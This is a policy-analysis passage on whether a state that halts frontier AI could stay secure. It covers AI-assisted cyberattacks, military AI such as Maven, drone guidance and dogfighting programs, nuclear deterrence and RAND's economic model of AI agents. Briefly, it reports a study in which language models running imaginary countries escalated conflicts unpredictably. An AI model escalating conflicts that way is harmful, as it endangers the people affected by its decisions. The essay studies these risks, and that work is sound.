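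Most attackers have therefore not needed a brilliant new method. The NCSC says the same of the AI-assisted attacks it has seen since September 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the attackers exploited known kinds of weakness, and AI made the attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. This is partly good news for a halting state, which can reduce these weaknesses without frontier AI. But it has had that opportunity for years, and cheaper attacks will reach organisations that were not previously worth an attacker's time.

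### The window before systems are hardened

Scher and colleagues count wide-scale cyberattacks among the risks of advanced AI. They list early help for defenders among the alternatives to a halt, but do not think it would be enough. Such help would also take time to work, so attackers could have the advantage until defenders have hardened their systems, even if AI eventually favours defence. This period could last longer for a state that halts while a rival continues, because the rival's agents could improve faster than the state can replace its equipment.

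A simple model shows what determines the length of this window for a single flaw. Count the days from the release of a program. If the defender has a patch ready on day F and needs d more days to install it, and the attacker finds the flaw on day A, then the system is exposed for

F + d − A days,

or not at all if the result is zero or less. Suppose the defender has a patch after 5 days and takes 30 days to install it, while the attacker needs 10 days to find the flaw. The system is exposed for 25 days. If better agents let the attacker find it in one day, the exposure rises to 34 days. But if the defender also cuts installation to one day, it falls to 5.

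In this example, slow installation does more harm than the rival's better AI. Haigh accordingly advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, and to disconnect systems that they can't scan, patch or monitor. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he says that the tools and standards for protection already exist, but that organisations now need to use them more urgently. He thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves, but warns that AISI's December result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

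The calculation assumes, however, that the defender finds the flaw. If its frozen model never finds it, the defender has no patch to install and stays exposed until someone notices the attack. For example, a company that had tested the Zero Energy network with Sol would have found no way in and might have declared it safe, but Astra would have broken in a few months later.

A halting state has strong reason not to rely on patching alone. Verified code and memory-safe languages remove whole classes of flaws without anyone having to find each one, and separating networks limits how far an intruder can get. These changes take time, especially in industries that keep equipment for decades. A state that planned to halt could use the years beforehand to replace its most exposed systems, and could search the rest for flaws with its best models before they fell behind its rival's.

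Where this work is unfinished, the state has to be able to keep operating during an attack. In late November 2026 an attack disrupted some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI tools appeared to have enabled it, though the investigation was not finished. The department kept paying pensions and benefits as normal.

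## Combat systems, military planning and deterrence

Armed forces already use narrow AI to fly aircraft and steer drones, and most proposed halts would leave that software largely unrestricted. General models now help with planning and choosing targets, and a rival's advantage in these tasks could grow during a halt. Some writers expect superintelligence to produce weapons that no other state could resist.

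### Computer pilots

In August 2020 DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters against one another using only guns. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then fought an experienced Air Force pilot, who wore a virtual-reality headset, and won all five rounds. The program had learned by trial and error over the equivalent of at least 12 years of simulated flying.

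The score makes the program look better than it was. The program received its opponent's exact position from the simulator at every moment, which no real sensor can provide. It also fired during head-on passes, which Air Force training rules forbid because the aircraft might collide. Five rounds against one pilot are a small sample, and he survived longest in the last round, after changing his tactics.

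DARPA next put such programs into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board. The aircraft made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight software during that time. In the final month, the X-62A fought a crewed F-16, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. DARPA says the safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights, but it did not say who won. The flights are good evidence that a learned program can handle close combat within safety rules, but they don't show that it fights better than a person.

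A program can practise dogfighting endlessly in a simulator, much as it can practise chess, because engineers know the physics well enough to model it. General AI should therefore add little to the program's skill as a pilot. It might add more before the fight, by helping to design the aircraft or decide where to send it. Most modern air combat is fought with missiles from beyond visual range rather than in dogfights.

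### Drone guidance in Ukraine

Small attack drones in Ukraine often lose their radio link just before they hit, because of jamming or because they have dropped behind a hill or building. Terminal guidance software steers the drone over the last few hundred metres. An operator usually chooses the target and marks it in the video. The software then finds it in each new frame and steers to keep it in the centre, but can lose it behind smoke or trees.

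Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, estimated in 2025 that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At those rates, a unit needs on average five to ten drones per hit without guidance and fewer than two with it. If a drone costs $500 and guidance adds $100, raising the hit rate from 15% to 75% cuts the cost per hit from about $3,300 to $800.

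These estimates come from interviews in Ukraine, not from controlled trials, and developers have a product to sell. The baseline hit rate is also uncertain. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who flew attack drones there, wrote in 2025 that 43% of his unit's sorties hit their target, or 20–30% if he counted missions that the unit called off. From a base of 43%, the same guidance would less than double the hit rate. Crews on both sides have also avoided jamming without AI, by flying drones on a long fibre-optic cable.

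A halting state could keep developing guidance like this. Training a standard image detector is roughly estimated to take less than 10^20 FLOP, which is a hundredth of the MIRI draft's threshold for approval. ControlAI's rules would not obviously affect it either. The rival's general agents might write new versions faster, but the rival would still need combat footage and factories.

### The Maven Smart System

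The Pentagon's Project Maven began in 2017 as a narrow system. Its image-recognition programs searched drone video for people and vehicles because analysts had far more video than they could watch. The software company Palantir supplies the present version, the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, sensor data and reports on troop positions in one display. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes how an officer can turn something on the screen into a proposed strike, with a choice of available weapons. Users can also question the system in ordinary language through a general model, which was Anthropic's Claude when the American and Israeli war against Iran began in February 2026.

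According to Washington Post reporting relayed in News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), Maven and Claude together proposed hundreds of targets before the war, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The two systems also helped assess damage after strikes. The sources were unnamed, and Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment.

The strongest claims about Maven are that it saves staff time. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American advocacy group, reports that 20 soldiers using Maven in exercises were about as efficient as a targeting team of 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. However, an exercise is much easier than a war, and efficiency does not measure whether the soldiers chose the right targets. In tests that Bloomberg reported in 2024, Maven was less accurate than human analysts, identifying objects correctly about 60% of the time compared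 with their 84%.

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps did much of the early work with the system described in *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). The eventual goal is to help a commander "process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour", according to Probasco's report as quoted in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

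American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours, which CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But the count also depends on how many aircraft and guided weapons were available and on months of preparation, so not all of the increase can be attributed to the software. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Newsmax how Maven had performed.

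The effect on the war itself is much less clear. American forces had struck 13,000 targets after a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), and by July their commander had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Iran lost its supreme leader on the first day, but in late November it was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that tried to pass the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

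Speed also left less time to catch errors. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The Pentagon has not released its investigation. O'Connor cites press reports that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI, so better software alone might not have prevented it. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, says AI that copies existing military routines can make their errors happen faster.

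*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where American forces introduced it in December 2017. The investigation also describes how, during the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said that they were farm workers on their way home, but the American military rejected his claim. The software did the narrow task of detecting the vehicle, but someone still had to work out who was inside.

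### Where generality might help

Judging who is in a vehicle, or whether hitting it would help to end a war, takes knowledge from many fields. A general model could in principle compare video of the vehicle with local farming hours, intercepted calls and what the enemy stands to gain. Current models are fast at such work but not reliably good. In an American Air Force experiment in 2025, software produced ten plans in about ten seconds, while human staff took 16 minutes to produce three. The general who described the results said that not all of the software's plans were workable. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five language models in charge of imaginary countries and found that all five tended to escalate conflicts in ways that were hard to predict.

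Neither test used the newest models, and a rival's planning agents may improve a lot. But no one has yet shown that a general model changed the result of a campaign. Armed forces can rarely run the same battle with and without such a model, so a rival could have an advantage for some time before anyone could measure it.

A state that halted frontier development would not immediately lose the military AI tools it already uses. Maven's image recognition is narrow AI, and its language model would count as one developed before the halt. Just before the Iran war, the American government barred its agencies from using Claude and gave them six months to remove it. The Pentagon has considered models from Google, OpenAI and xAI as replacements. A state that relies on a company's model therefore needs its own copy or a contract that survives a dispute. Weaker states also try to use the same commercial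 models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that an Iran-linked user had tried to use Claude to target American naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* (2026).

### The decisive-weapon claim

The discussion so far assumes that the rival has only somewhat better versions of today's systems. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects far more from superintelligence. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. Each year would then bring at least ten years of normal progress, so a lead of two or three years would amount to 20 or 30 years of technology.

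He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. An American-led coalition with better sensors, stealth aircraft and guided weapons defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

Aschenbrenner thinks such a lead could also defeat a nuclear power. New sensors might find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones might sabotage them, and thousands of interceptors might stop any remaining missiles. He writes that a lead of a few months might be sufficient if AI progress became fast enough.

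*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its opponents even though they kept their nuclear deterrent, perhaps with a cyberweapon that destroyed a country's critical infrastructure all at once. A "strategic monopoly" would remove the deterrent as well, for example by making the oceans transparent enough to find every submarine. A state that halts frontier development might therefore keep its nuclear deterrent while the rest of its armed forces became almost useless.

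Government advisers take the idea seriously. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Jim Mitre of RAND told American senators in 2025 that AGI might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon". His example was a first cyber strike that left the victim unable to retaliate. None of these writers can describe the weapon in enough detail to test whether it would work, and they acknowledge that some of the possibilities can't be foreseen today.

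### The second offset

The weapons that won the Gulf War were developed to offset a Soviet advantage in numbers. In the 1970s the Soviet Union and its allies had about three times as many tanks in Europe as NATO. American defence officials, led by Harold Brown and William Perry, chose to fund radar that could track vehicles far behind the front, missiles that could hit them there, and stealth aircraft that could get past air defences, rather than match the Soviet side tank for tank. This was later called the second offset; the first was nuclear weapons.

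These systems are an encouraging precedent for narrow technology, because each did a particular job and together they threatened the tank columns on which Soviet plans depended. But they never had to stop a Soviet attack, and the victory over Iraq is weaker evidence than it looks. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that advanced weapons did so well because Iraqi units made serious mistakes, such as failing to dig in properly or post lookouts. A more skilful army with the same equipment would have been a harder target.

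The comparison also fails for a more basic reason. The United States used more advanced technology to make up for smaller forces, and its weapons drew on a large civilian electronics industry that kept improving. A halting state would have to use larger forces, or a few excellent narrow systems, to make up for less advanced general technology. In that respect it would be closer to the Soviet Union, which could not match American microchips. The Soviet Union still deterred an invasion with its nuclear weapons, but it spent a ruinous share of its income on defence.

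### Opponents who adapt

Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks that forecasts of decisive weapons don't account for the opponent. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an article for the university's Perry World House, Weisiger (2025) distinguishes better decisions from faster ones.

A sensible opponent limits what better decisions can achieve by being unpredictable. Suppose an attacker can take either of two roads and the defender can block only one. If the attacker tosses a coin in private, even a perfect intelligence will guess wrong half the time, though it can still work out which gamble is best. Weisiger's example is the German conquest of France in 1940, which succeeded because the main attack came where the Allies did not expect it. If they had recognised the plan sooner, they might have cut off and surrounded the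 German army.

When one side gains speed, the other develops countermeasures. In Ukraine, both sides answered drones with jammers and with simple nets over roads. An army that spreads out and hides gives an attacker fewer large targets, and crossing a well-defended area still brings heavy losses, even by the safest route. Any system that gives one side a large advantage also becomes a priority target for the other, so keeping the advantage depends partly on the industrial capacity to replace what is destroyed.

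Weisiger accepts that AGI would bring real military benefits, but expects many of the benefits of speed to arrive before AGI does. That would help a halting state, which could keep fast narrow systems for air defence or drone combat. He also expects early military AGI to have blind spots that an enemy could find. But he assumes the enemy can respond in time. If the rival's agents invented new weapons every few months and the halting state's engineers took three years to counter each one, the rival would have newer weapons by the time each counter was ready.

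### Nuclear deterrence

The political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear weapons can protect a state even from a much stronger one in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection commissioned by Perry World House and RAND. His example is North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy but is fairly safe from invasion because it might destroy cities even while losing the war. Fearon sees only two ways for AGI to undo this protection. The attacker would have to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons before they could be used, or build an almost perfect defence against them.

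Destroying them means finding submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores and hitting them all at nearly the same time. Suppose there are 100 such targets, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the results are independent, the chance of destroying them all is

0.99^100 ≈ 37%.

For a 99% chance of complete success, the attacker would need about a 99.99% chance of success against each target. The attacker could not rehearse the whole attack, so it would not know whether its estimates were right. The defender can also add decoys and move its launchers at random.

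The calculation treats the results as independent, which favours the defender, but one flaw in the command system might disable every launcher at once. Fearon therefore recommends isolating the system's computers from outside networks much more strictly (air-gapping) and giving both sender and receiver codes on paper. A cyberattack on communications would probably be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow it by dropping bombs or overthrowing the government.

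A near-perfect missile defence would have to cope with manoeuvring missiles, large numbers of decoys, and weapons not delivered by missile, such as Poseidon, the nuclear-powered torpedo Russia is already developing. Fearon raises the possibility that a frightened state would smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory. This would preserve deterrence but be very dangerous, because a stolen or misread device could start the war it was meant to prevent.

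Aschenbrenner and Fearon disagree partly about what is physically possible and partly about how quickly countermeasures can be ready. The halting state must complete its countermeasures before the rival can exploit a weakness, and large weapons take years to build. The United States began planning its Columbia-class missile submarines in the 2000s and expects the first patrol around 2030. Deploying decoys, changing codes and moving launchers more often is much quicker. A first strike and missile defence can also support each other, because a defence that would fail against hundreds of missiles might stop the few that survived the first strike.

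Fearon's argument seems the better one for the first years after a halt. It relies on measures that engineers understand, whereas Aschenbrenner's requires several unproven technologies to work together without a rehearsal. The judgement is much less certain over decades. Fearon has no answer to an AI that could manipulate a country's leaders at will, although he doubts that one is possible. His argument also does not help a halting state that has no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to use them on its behalf.

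### Limited wars

Most wars are about something less than national survival, which both helps and hurts a state that has halted frontier AI development. A rival that wants an island, a border district or a change of policy has to decide whether it is worth fighting for. It gains little from a weapon that could destroy its opponent but could not produce a government that people obey. As Weisiger points out, the United States did not fail in Afghanistan and Iraq for lack of military power.

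Iran's war with the United States gives this view some recent support. Nine months into the war, Iran had denied the United States a conclusive victory, despite having no nuclear weapons and far weaker AI. It relied largely on missiles and its position beside a narrow shipping route, and it suffered terrible damage. This is limited evidence, because the United States had today's AI, not superintelligence, and a flat country without such a position might have done worse.

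A nuclear threat is hardly believable when the stakes are small. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more may win even if its army is weaker. If neither side cares enough to take that risk, conventional forces decide the result, and the rival's better AI matters more. Fearon accepts that AGI could help a country seize marginal territory, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

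He expects AI to favour the defender overall once both sides have it, because attackers have to cross open ground where sensors can detect them. A halting state without AI would depend on older surveillance and targeting systems, which might still be enough to inflict heavy losses on an invader.

### Denial and the AGI Rideout strategy

Fearon's and Weisiger's arguments both point towards denial. In the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND defines denial as measures that make an attack look unlikely to succeed, such as hardening and hiding facilities. He distinguishes these from threats of punishment and from offers to make peace more attractive. Secure nuclear weapons deter mainly through the threat of punishment, but they can also keep a rival from turning its advantage into conquest.

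In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply similar reasoning to American policy. They want the United States to get through the transition to AGI without disaster, whoever leads at any given moment. Under their strategy, the country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an opponent's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

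The strategy is meant partly to protect American technological progress, so it is not a plan for a halt, but a halting state could still adopt much of it. The table gives a rough judgement of which measures need advanced AI.

| Measure | What it protects against | AI needed |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines, mobile launchers, hidden stores | A disarming first strike | None |
| Isolated command computers, paper codes | Interference with nuclear command | None |
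| Decoys and random movement | Better sensors and targeting | None, though narrow tools can help |
| Nets, jammers and interceptor drones | Drone swarms | Small narrow models for the interceptors |
| Dispersed forces and spare communications | Fast, accurate strikes | None |
| Searching military software for flaws | Cyberattack | General models, the newer the better |
| Working out counters to unfamiliar weapons | Technological surprise | Perhaps general models close to the rival's |

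Most items on the list require money, discipline and time more than AI. The last two are the weak ones. A state that is still developing frontier models can use them to imagine what its enemy might build and to test its own defences. A halting state would have to learn about those weapons from spies or from seeing them used. It could reduce this problem with a small, closely guarded research programme, but that might breach the halt.

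Cook and Pruet (2025), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argue that the existing American defence programme cannot preserve security against AI-enabled threats without entirely new elements. A halt would make adding them more urgent, but it would also spare the state some of the harms of advanced AI. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, describes AI competition as a marathon in which accidents, misuse and disruption count against a country's gains. A rival that deployed unreliable agents throughout its armed forces could lose part of its lead that way.

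Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a more aggressive option, in which states threaten to sabotage any project that seems close to giving its owner dominance. They expect states to make such threats and call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A halting state could make this threat without frontier AI, because it could hit a data centre with missiles. But it would have to know which project was dangerous, and an attack on a nuclear-armed rival could start a major war. The essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. These are safer, but mutual restraint requires the rival's cooperation, and in this scenario the rival has refused to stop.

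### Beall's two races

In his talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (Beall, 2025), former Pentagon official Mark Beall says governments confuse two races. The first is with China, for economic and military supremacy. The second is the race to superintelligence, which he describes as humanity against its own creations. He wants the United States to win the first "without triggering disaster in the second", and calls for faster military adoption of AI and a treaty with China on AGI.

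A state that halts frontier development can still compete in military AI if that race can be kept separate from the race to superintelligence. Systems already in use suggest that this is possible for some military tasks. Dogfighting programs, drone trackers and the image recognition in Maven are small, learn from specialised data and bring no one noticeably closer to superintelligence.

Military AI cannot be kept separate from frontier development where armed forces want general models. For Maven, the Pentagon used Claude, a commercial model that also writes software and searches for enzymes, rather than building a specialised military model. The replacements under discussion are just as general. Almost every improvement that would bring superintelligence closer would also help an army that wants better planning or faster weapons research. Military AI and superintelligence research also use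 the same chips, and inspectors could not tell from outside what a military data centre was training.

In the Perry World House collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that this overlap makes ordinary arms control very difficult, because inspectors would need access to states' military and economic secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies agree on standards to distinguish military systems from civilian ones, such as separate hardware or verifiable watermarks. Such standards might help keep narrow weapons legal under a halt, but they would not settle what to do about a general model that can both plan an air campaign and improve its own training code.

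A state could still base a workable halt on capability. It would allow narrow combat systems, keep its old general models for staff work and forbid training stronger ones. The state would then continue in Beall's first race at a disadvantage. The size of that disadvantage would depend on how much planning and weapons research turned out to matter compared with aircraft, drones and trained soldiers. It would also threaten the halt politically, because each military setback would give generals a reason to ask for a better model.

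## Economic strength: RAND's comparison of tools and agents

A halting state has to pay for its submarines, laboratories and secure software out of its own economy. If a rival's output grows much faster, the rival can eventually outspend it on everything. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, RAND researcher Tobias Sytsma (2025) estimates how fast that could happen by comparing two extreme futures for an advanced economy. In "Tool World", AI only helps people do their work. In "Agent World", AI can do any job at least as well as a person and can copy itself. Most of the proposed halts would leave a state between the two, though closer to Tool World.

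### How computing becomes labour

Both worlds begin in 2025 with the same output, population, machines and technology. Their yearly output Y then follows two slightly different formulas:

- Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1 − α)
- Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (L + ωN))^(1 − α)

K is the stock of buildings and machines, L is the number of human workers, and A is the level of technology. Sytsma sets α at 0.35, a standard value, so 1% more capital raises output by 0.35%. Agent World also has N AI agents, each doing the work of ω people.

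If ω is 1 and there is one agent for every human worker, the effective workforce doubles and output rises by a factor of 2^0.65 ≈ 1.57, even with no added capital. Tool World could match that only with more workers, more capital or better technology.

The agents run on computers, so their number depends on how much AI hardware the economy has bought. If C is the stock of that hardware,

- yearly change in C = sY/P − δC
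- N = χC

where s is the share of output that goes on AI hardware, P is the price of computing relative to 2025, δ is the fraction of the hardware that wears out each year, and χ is the number of agents that one unit of hardware can run. More agents produce more output, which pays for more hardware, which runs more agents.

Sytsma assumes that the price of computing falls by 15% a year, so the same money buys 1/0.85^20 ≈ 26 times as much computing in 2045 as in 2025. From some year between 2026 and 2030, agents can also replicate themselves. Sytsma models this by having χ rise as computing gets cheaper, at a rate that depends on a parameter η. If η is 1, each unit of hardware runs 26 times as many agents in 2045 as in 2025, so each dollar supports 26 × 26, or more than 600 times as many. If η is 0.1, each dollar supports only about 36 times as many.

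### How research raises technology

Technology improves when researchers find new ideas, and ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates. In Sytsma's account, the growth rate of technology is

λR/A^φ,

where R is research effort, λ is set so that technology grows by 0.9% in 2025, and φ is 0.45. (The printed equation differs slightly from this one, but it does not fit Sytsma's explanation that φ = 0 would mean no diminishing returns.) When technology doubles, the same research effort produces about 27% less growth.

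In Tool World, all researchers are human, and tools make each of them 10% to 90% more productive. Agent World adds AI researchers, each equal to between one and 20 human researchers, although one passage of the report puts the maximum at ten. Agents might also make ideas easier to find by organising their work better than people do, or harder to find by getting in each other's way. Sytsma allows for both possibilities by letting φ rise or fall by 0.03 as agents take over research.

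Hardly anyone has data on such quantities. Sytsma grades every number in the model by the evidence for it. He gives high grades to the ordinary economic numbers, such as population growth, but not to the numbers for AI.

| Quantity | Range | Sytsma's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in a researcher's output from AI tools | 10–90% | Weakly grounded |
| Share of output spent on AI hardware (s) | 0.3–10% | Weakly grounded |
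| Workers equal to one agent (ω) | 1–10 | Highly speculative |
| Human researchers equal to one AI researcher | 1–20 | Highly speculative |
| Agents per unit of hardware (χ) | 0.00001–0.01 | Highly speculative |
| First year of self-replication | 2026–2030 | Pure speculation |
| Effect of cheaper computing on agent numbers (η) | 0.1–1 | Pure speculation |
| Change in φ as agents take over research | −0.03 to 0.03 | Pure speculation |

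Sytsma used a statistical method to find which numbers best predicted the gap between the worlds. Three mattered far more than the rest: χ, which came first, the share of output spent on hardware, and the research ability of agents. The importance of the first two is unsurprising, since χ varies by a factor of 1,000 and the spending share by a factor of 33, which together let the number of agents vary more than 30,000-fold. The range for χ may be too low. At its upper end, one agent needs about 100 petaFLOP-days of computing (a petaFLOP-day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP). By Sytsma's figures, an agent that computed as much as a human brain would need only a quarter of a petaFLOP-day for each working day. The comparison is rough, because Sytsma does not state what period the 100 petaFLOP-days cover, but agents could need much less computing than in any of the simulations.

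### What the 1,000 simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times from 2025 to 2045, each time with a different random choice of numbers from these ranges.

| | Mean yearly growth | Median yearly growth | Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World's economy grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World's on average, and 2.6 points faster in the median run. By the end, it was 3.55 times as large on average.

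That last figure gives a misleading idea of a typical run. At the median rates of 4.6% and 2.0%, the ratio between the two economies would be

- after five years, (1.046/1.020)^5 ≈ 1.13
- after 20 years, (1.046/1.020)^20 ≈ 1.65

Even the mean rates, 5.8% and 2.0%, give a ratio of only 2.08 after 20 years. The average reaches 3.55 because growth compounds, so a few very fast runs raise it far more than slow runs lower it. If nine of ten runs grew at 4.6% and the tenth at 18.7%, the tenth would end up almost 21 times as large as Tool World and would lift the average ratio from 1.65 to 3.55. Sytsma mentions runs in which Agent World became several orders of magnitude larger. At most three of the 1,000 runs can have reached a ratio of 1,000, because four would have pushed the average above 3.55 by themselves.

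The difference between a ratio of 1.65 and one of 3.55 could decide whether a halting state can afford to defend itself. Assume that the two states' economies start out the same size and the rival spends 3% of its output on its armed forces. To match that spending, the halting state would have to spend 3.4% of its own output at a ratio of 1.13, 5% at 1.65, and 10.7% at 3.55. Rich democracies have sustained 5% for long periods in peacetime. More than 10% would be much harder to sustain, although denial should cost less than matching the rival's budget.

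The gap also takes time to open, with Agent World beginning to pull ahead within 10 to 15 years in most runs. The figure of 1.13 after five years may therefore overstate the early difference, in which case the gap would widen faster in later years. If the two economies grew equally fast for 12 years and still ended at a ratio of 1.65, Agent World would have to grow by about 8.6% a year for the last eight.

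Most of the gain comes late, so it is worth less in today's money. Sytsma discounts future output by 8% a year. At that rate, he finds, Tool World would need another benefit, such as safety, worth 1.2 to 2.8 years of present output to make up for the output it loses by 2045. If the growth gap continued after 2045, the loss would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 years of output. A rival also has a strong reason to hurry, because bringing self-replication forward by one year is worth about 60% of a year's output in the median run. This makes it harder to persuade the rival to join a halt.

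### When tools win, and when agents add little

Tool World grew faster in about 2% of the runs, by an average of only 0.1 points. Sytsma explains that agents in these runs were inefficient and had little hardware to run on. The equations for research may also help explain the result, because they include the benefit of AI tools to researchers in Tool World but count only unaided people and agents in Agent World. A real rival would give its researchers the tools as well, so these runs are not good evidence that tools can beat agents.

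Partial automation did little, which is a more useful result for the halting state. Agent World grew only slightly faster than Tool World when agents made up less than a quarter of the research workforce. When they made up at least 90%, Agent World was growing much faster by 2045, although different passages of the report give the advantage as more than 15, 25 or 30 points. Sytsma attributes the jump to the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which only a very large number of agents can overcome. In the most automated runs, technology growth fell below its starting rate in the late 2030s and recovered only after 2042.

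Some of that jump is arithmetic. If agents are as good at research as people and make up a share q of all researchers, total research effort is 1/(1 − q) times what the people could do alone. That is 1.33 times as much when agents are 25% of researchers, twice as much at 50%, ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. Going from 50% to 90% therefore multiplies research effort by five, although the share itself less than doubles. The runs with the most AI researchers also have cheap agents and plenty of hardware, so a rival could not reach such growth just by deciding to automate its laboratories.

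### Tools that help only researchers

In the model, tools affect the economy only through research. They don't directly make nurses, accountants or builders more productive, even though Sytsma bases the 10–90% range partly on studies of ordinary occupations, which found gains of 14–60%. If tools made the average worker 20% more productive by 2045, annual growth would be about 0.6 percentage points higher under the production formula, three times the total benefit Sytsma finds for tools.

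Tool World also has no machines that can replace a worker, though most halts would permit them in narrow fields. A self-driving lorry, for example, does a driver's job, and even the MIRI draft could allow one. If narrow machines took over a tenth of all work and the people they replaced found other jobs, output would be about 7% higher before any extra investment.

The upper limit of 90% also matters. Tools that made researchers five times as productive would at first raise technology growth from 0.9% to 4.5% a year and output growth by roughly 2.3 percentage points, which is close to the median gap between the worlds. A fivefold gain seems optimistic for research as a whole. AlphaFold, for example, saved months on one step, but biologists still had to do all the others. The tools of a state under the MIRI draft's limits on research might also fall near the bottom of the range.

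Overall, Sytsma probably underestimates what a halting state could achieve. An extra half point or so of growth would lower the median ratio in 2045 from 1.65 to about 1.5, though it would not close the 2.6-point gap.

### Agents that are safe and can replace anyone

Agent World rests on more generous assumptions. Sytsma assumes that the agents do what people want, that no one resists them, and that they can substitute perfectly for human workers. He chose these assumptions to estimate an upper bound on the gains, and he acknowledges that studies of present-day AI show it working alongside people more than replacing them.

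Without perfect substitution, the human workforce would limit growth in Agent World too. If people still had to do a fifth of the work behind every product, the effective workforce could grow no more than fivefold, however many agents the economy had, and the runs with the fastest growth would disappear. Electricity might also limit growth. Some simulations have thousands of agents per person by 2045, but the model doesn't account for whether there would be enough power to run them. Sytsma cites a forecast that AI data centres could need 327 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, nearly four times the 2022 level.

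Accidents would also reduce the rival's output. In the RAND paper that compares AI competition to a marathon, Jackson argues that countries that lose the race to develop advanced AI could still come out ahead if they manage its risks better. He cites a 2026 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, in which only one in five companies already using AI said they had mature rules for autonomous agents. But accidents would have to reduce the rival's output by about 12% to cancel a ratio of 1.13, and by 40% to cancel a ratio of 1.65. Jackson's argument is therefore plausible for the first years, when the rival's lead is small and its agents are new, but later it would take repeated disasters to cancel the lead.

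### Two economies that never meet

Sytsma models each economy separately, so the one with agents and the one without never trade, copy each other's inventions, compete for resources or fight. Sytsma acknowledges that the report cannot show whether a country without agents would catch up by importing technology or fall permanently behind.

Trade would probably help the halting state at first. It could buy cheaper goods made with the help of the rival's agents and copy any designs or methods the rival published. A post in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, makes a related argument about countries without their own frontier AI, such as Britain and Japan. AI needs factories, physical labour, expert knowledge and relationships with suppliers to produce anything of value, and most of these are outside the United States. Companies that sell a general-purpose technology often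 keep only a small fraction of the value it creates, so much of the gain could go to the countries that use it.

That argument depends on access to frontier AI, which the post calls the most important thing for such countries to secure. A halting state that banned foreign agents would give up this access, and one that allowed them would be relying on the technology it had tried to stop. The halting state could still sell the rival machine tools, chips or minerals, which might become very valuable if agents were plentiful and factories scarce. But a rival that controlled most of the world's production could cut off supplies in a crisis, and the same post warns that the country with superintelligence might end up producing 99% of the world's output. Trade would then make the halting state richer but less secure.

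Economists' forecasts of how much AI will add to yearly growth over the next decade differ by more than any of these adjustments. Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, reports published forecasts from 0.1% to 30%. Sytsma's average gap of 3.8 points is towards the lower end of that range.

### Ding's case for diffusion

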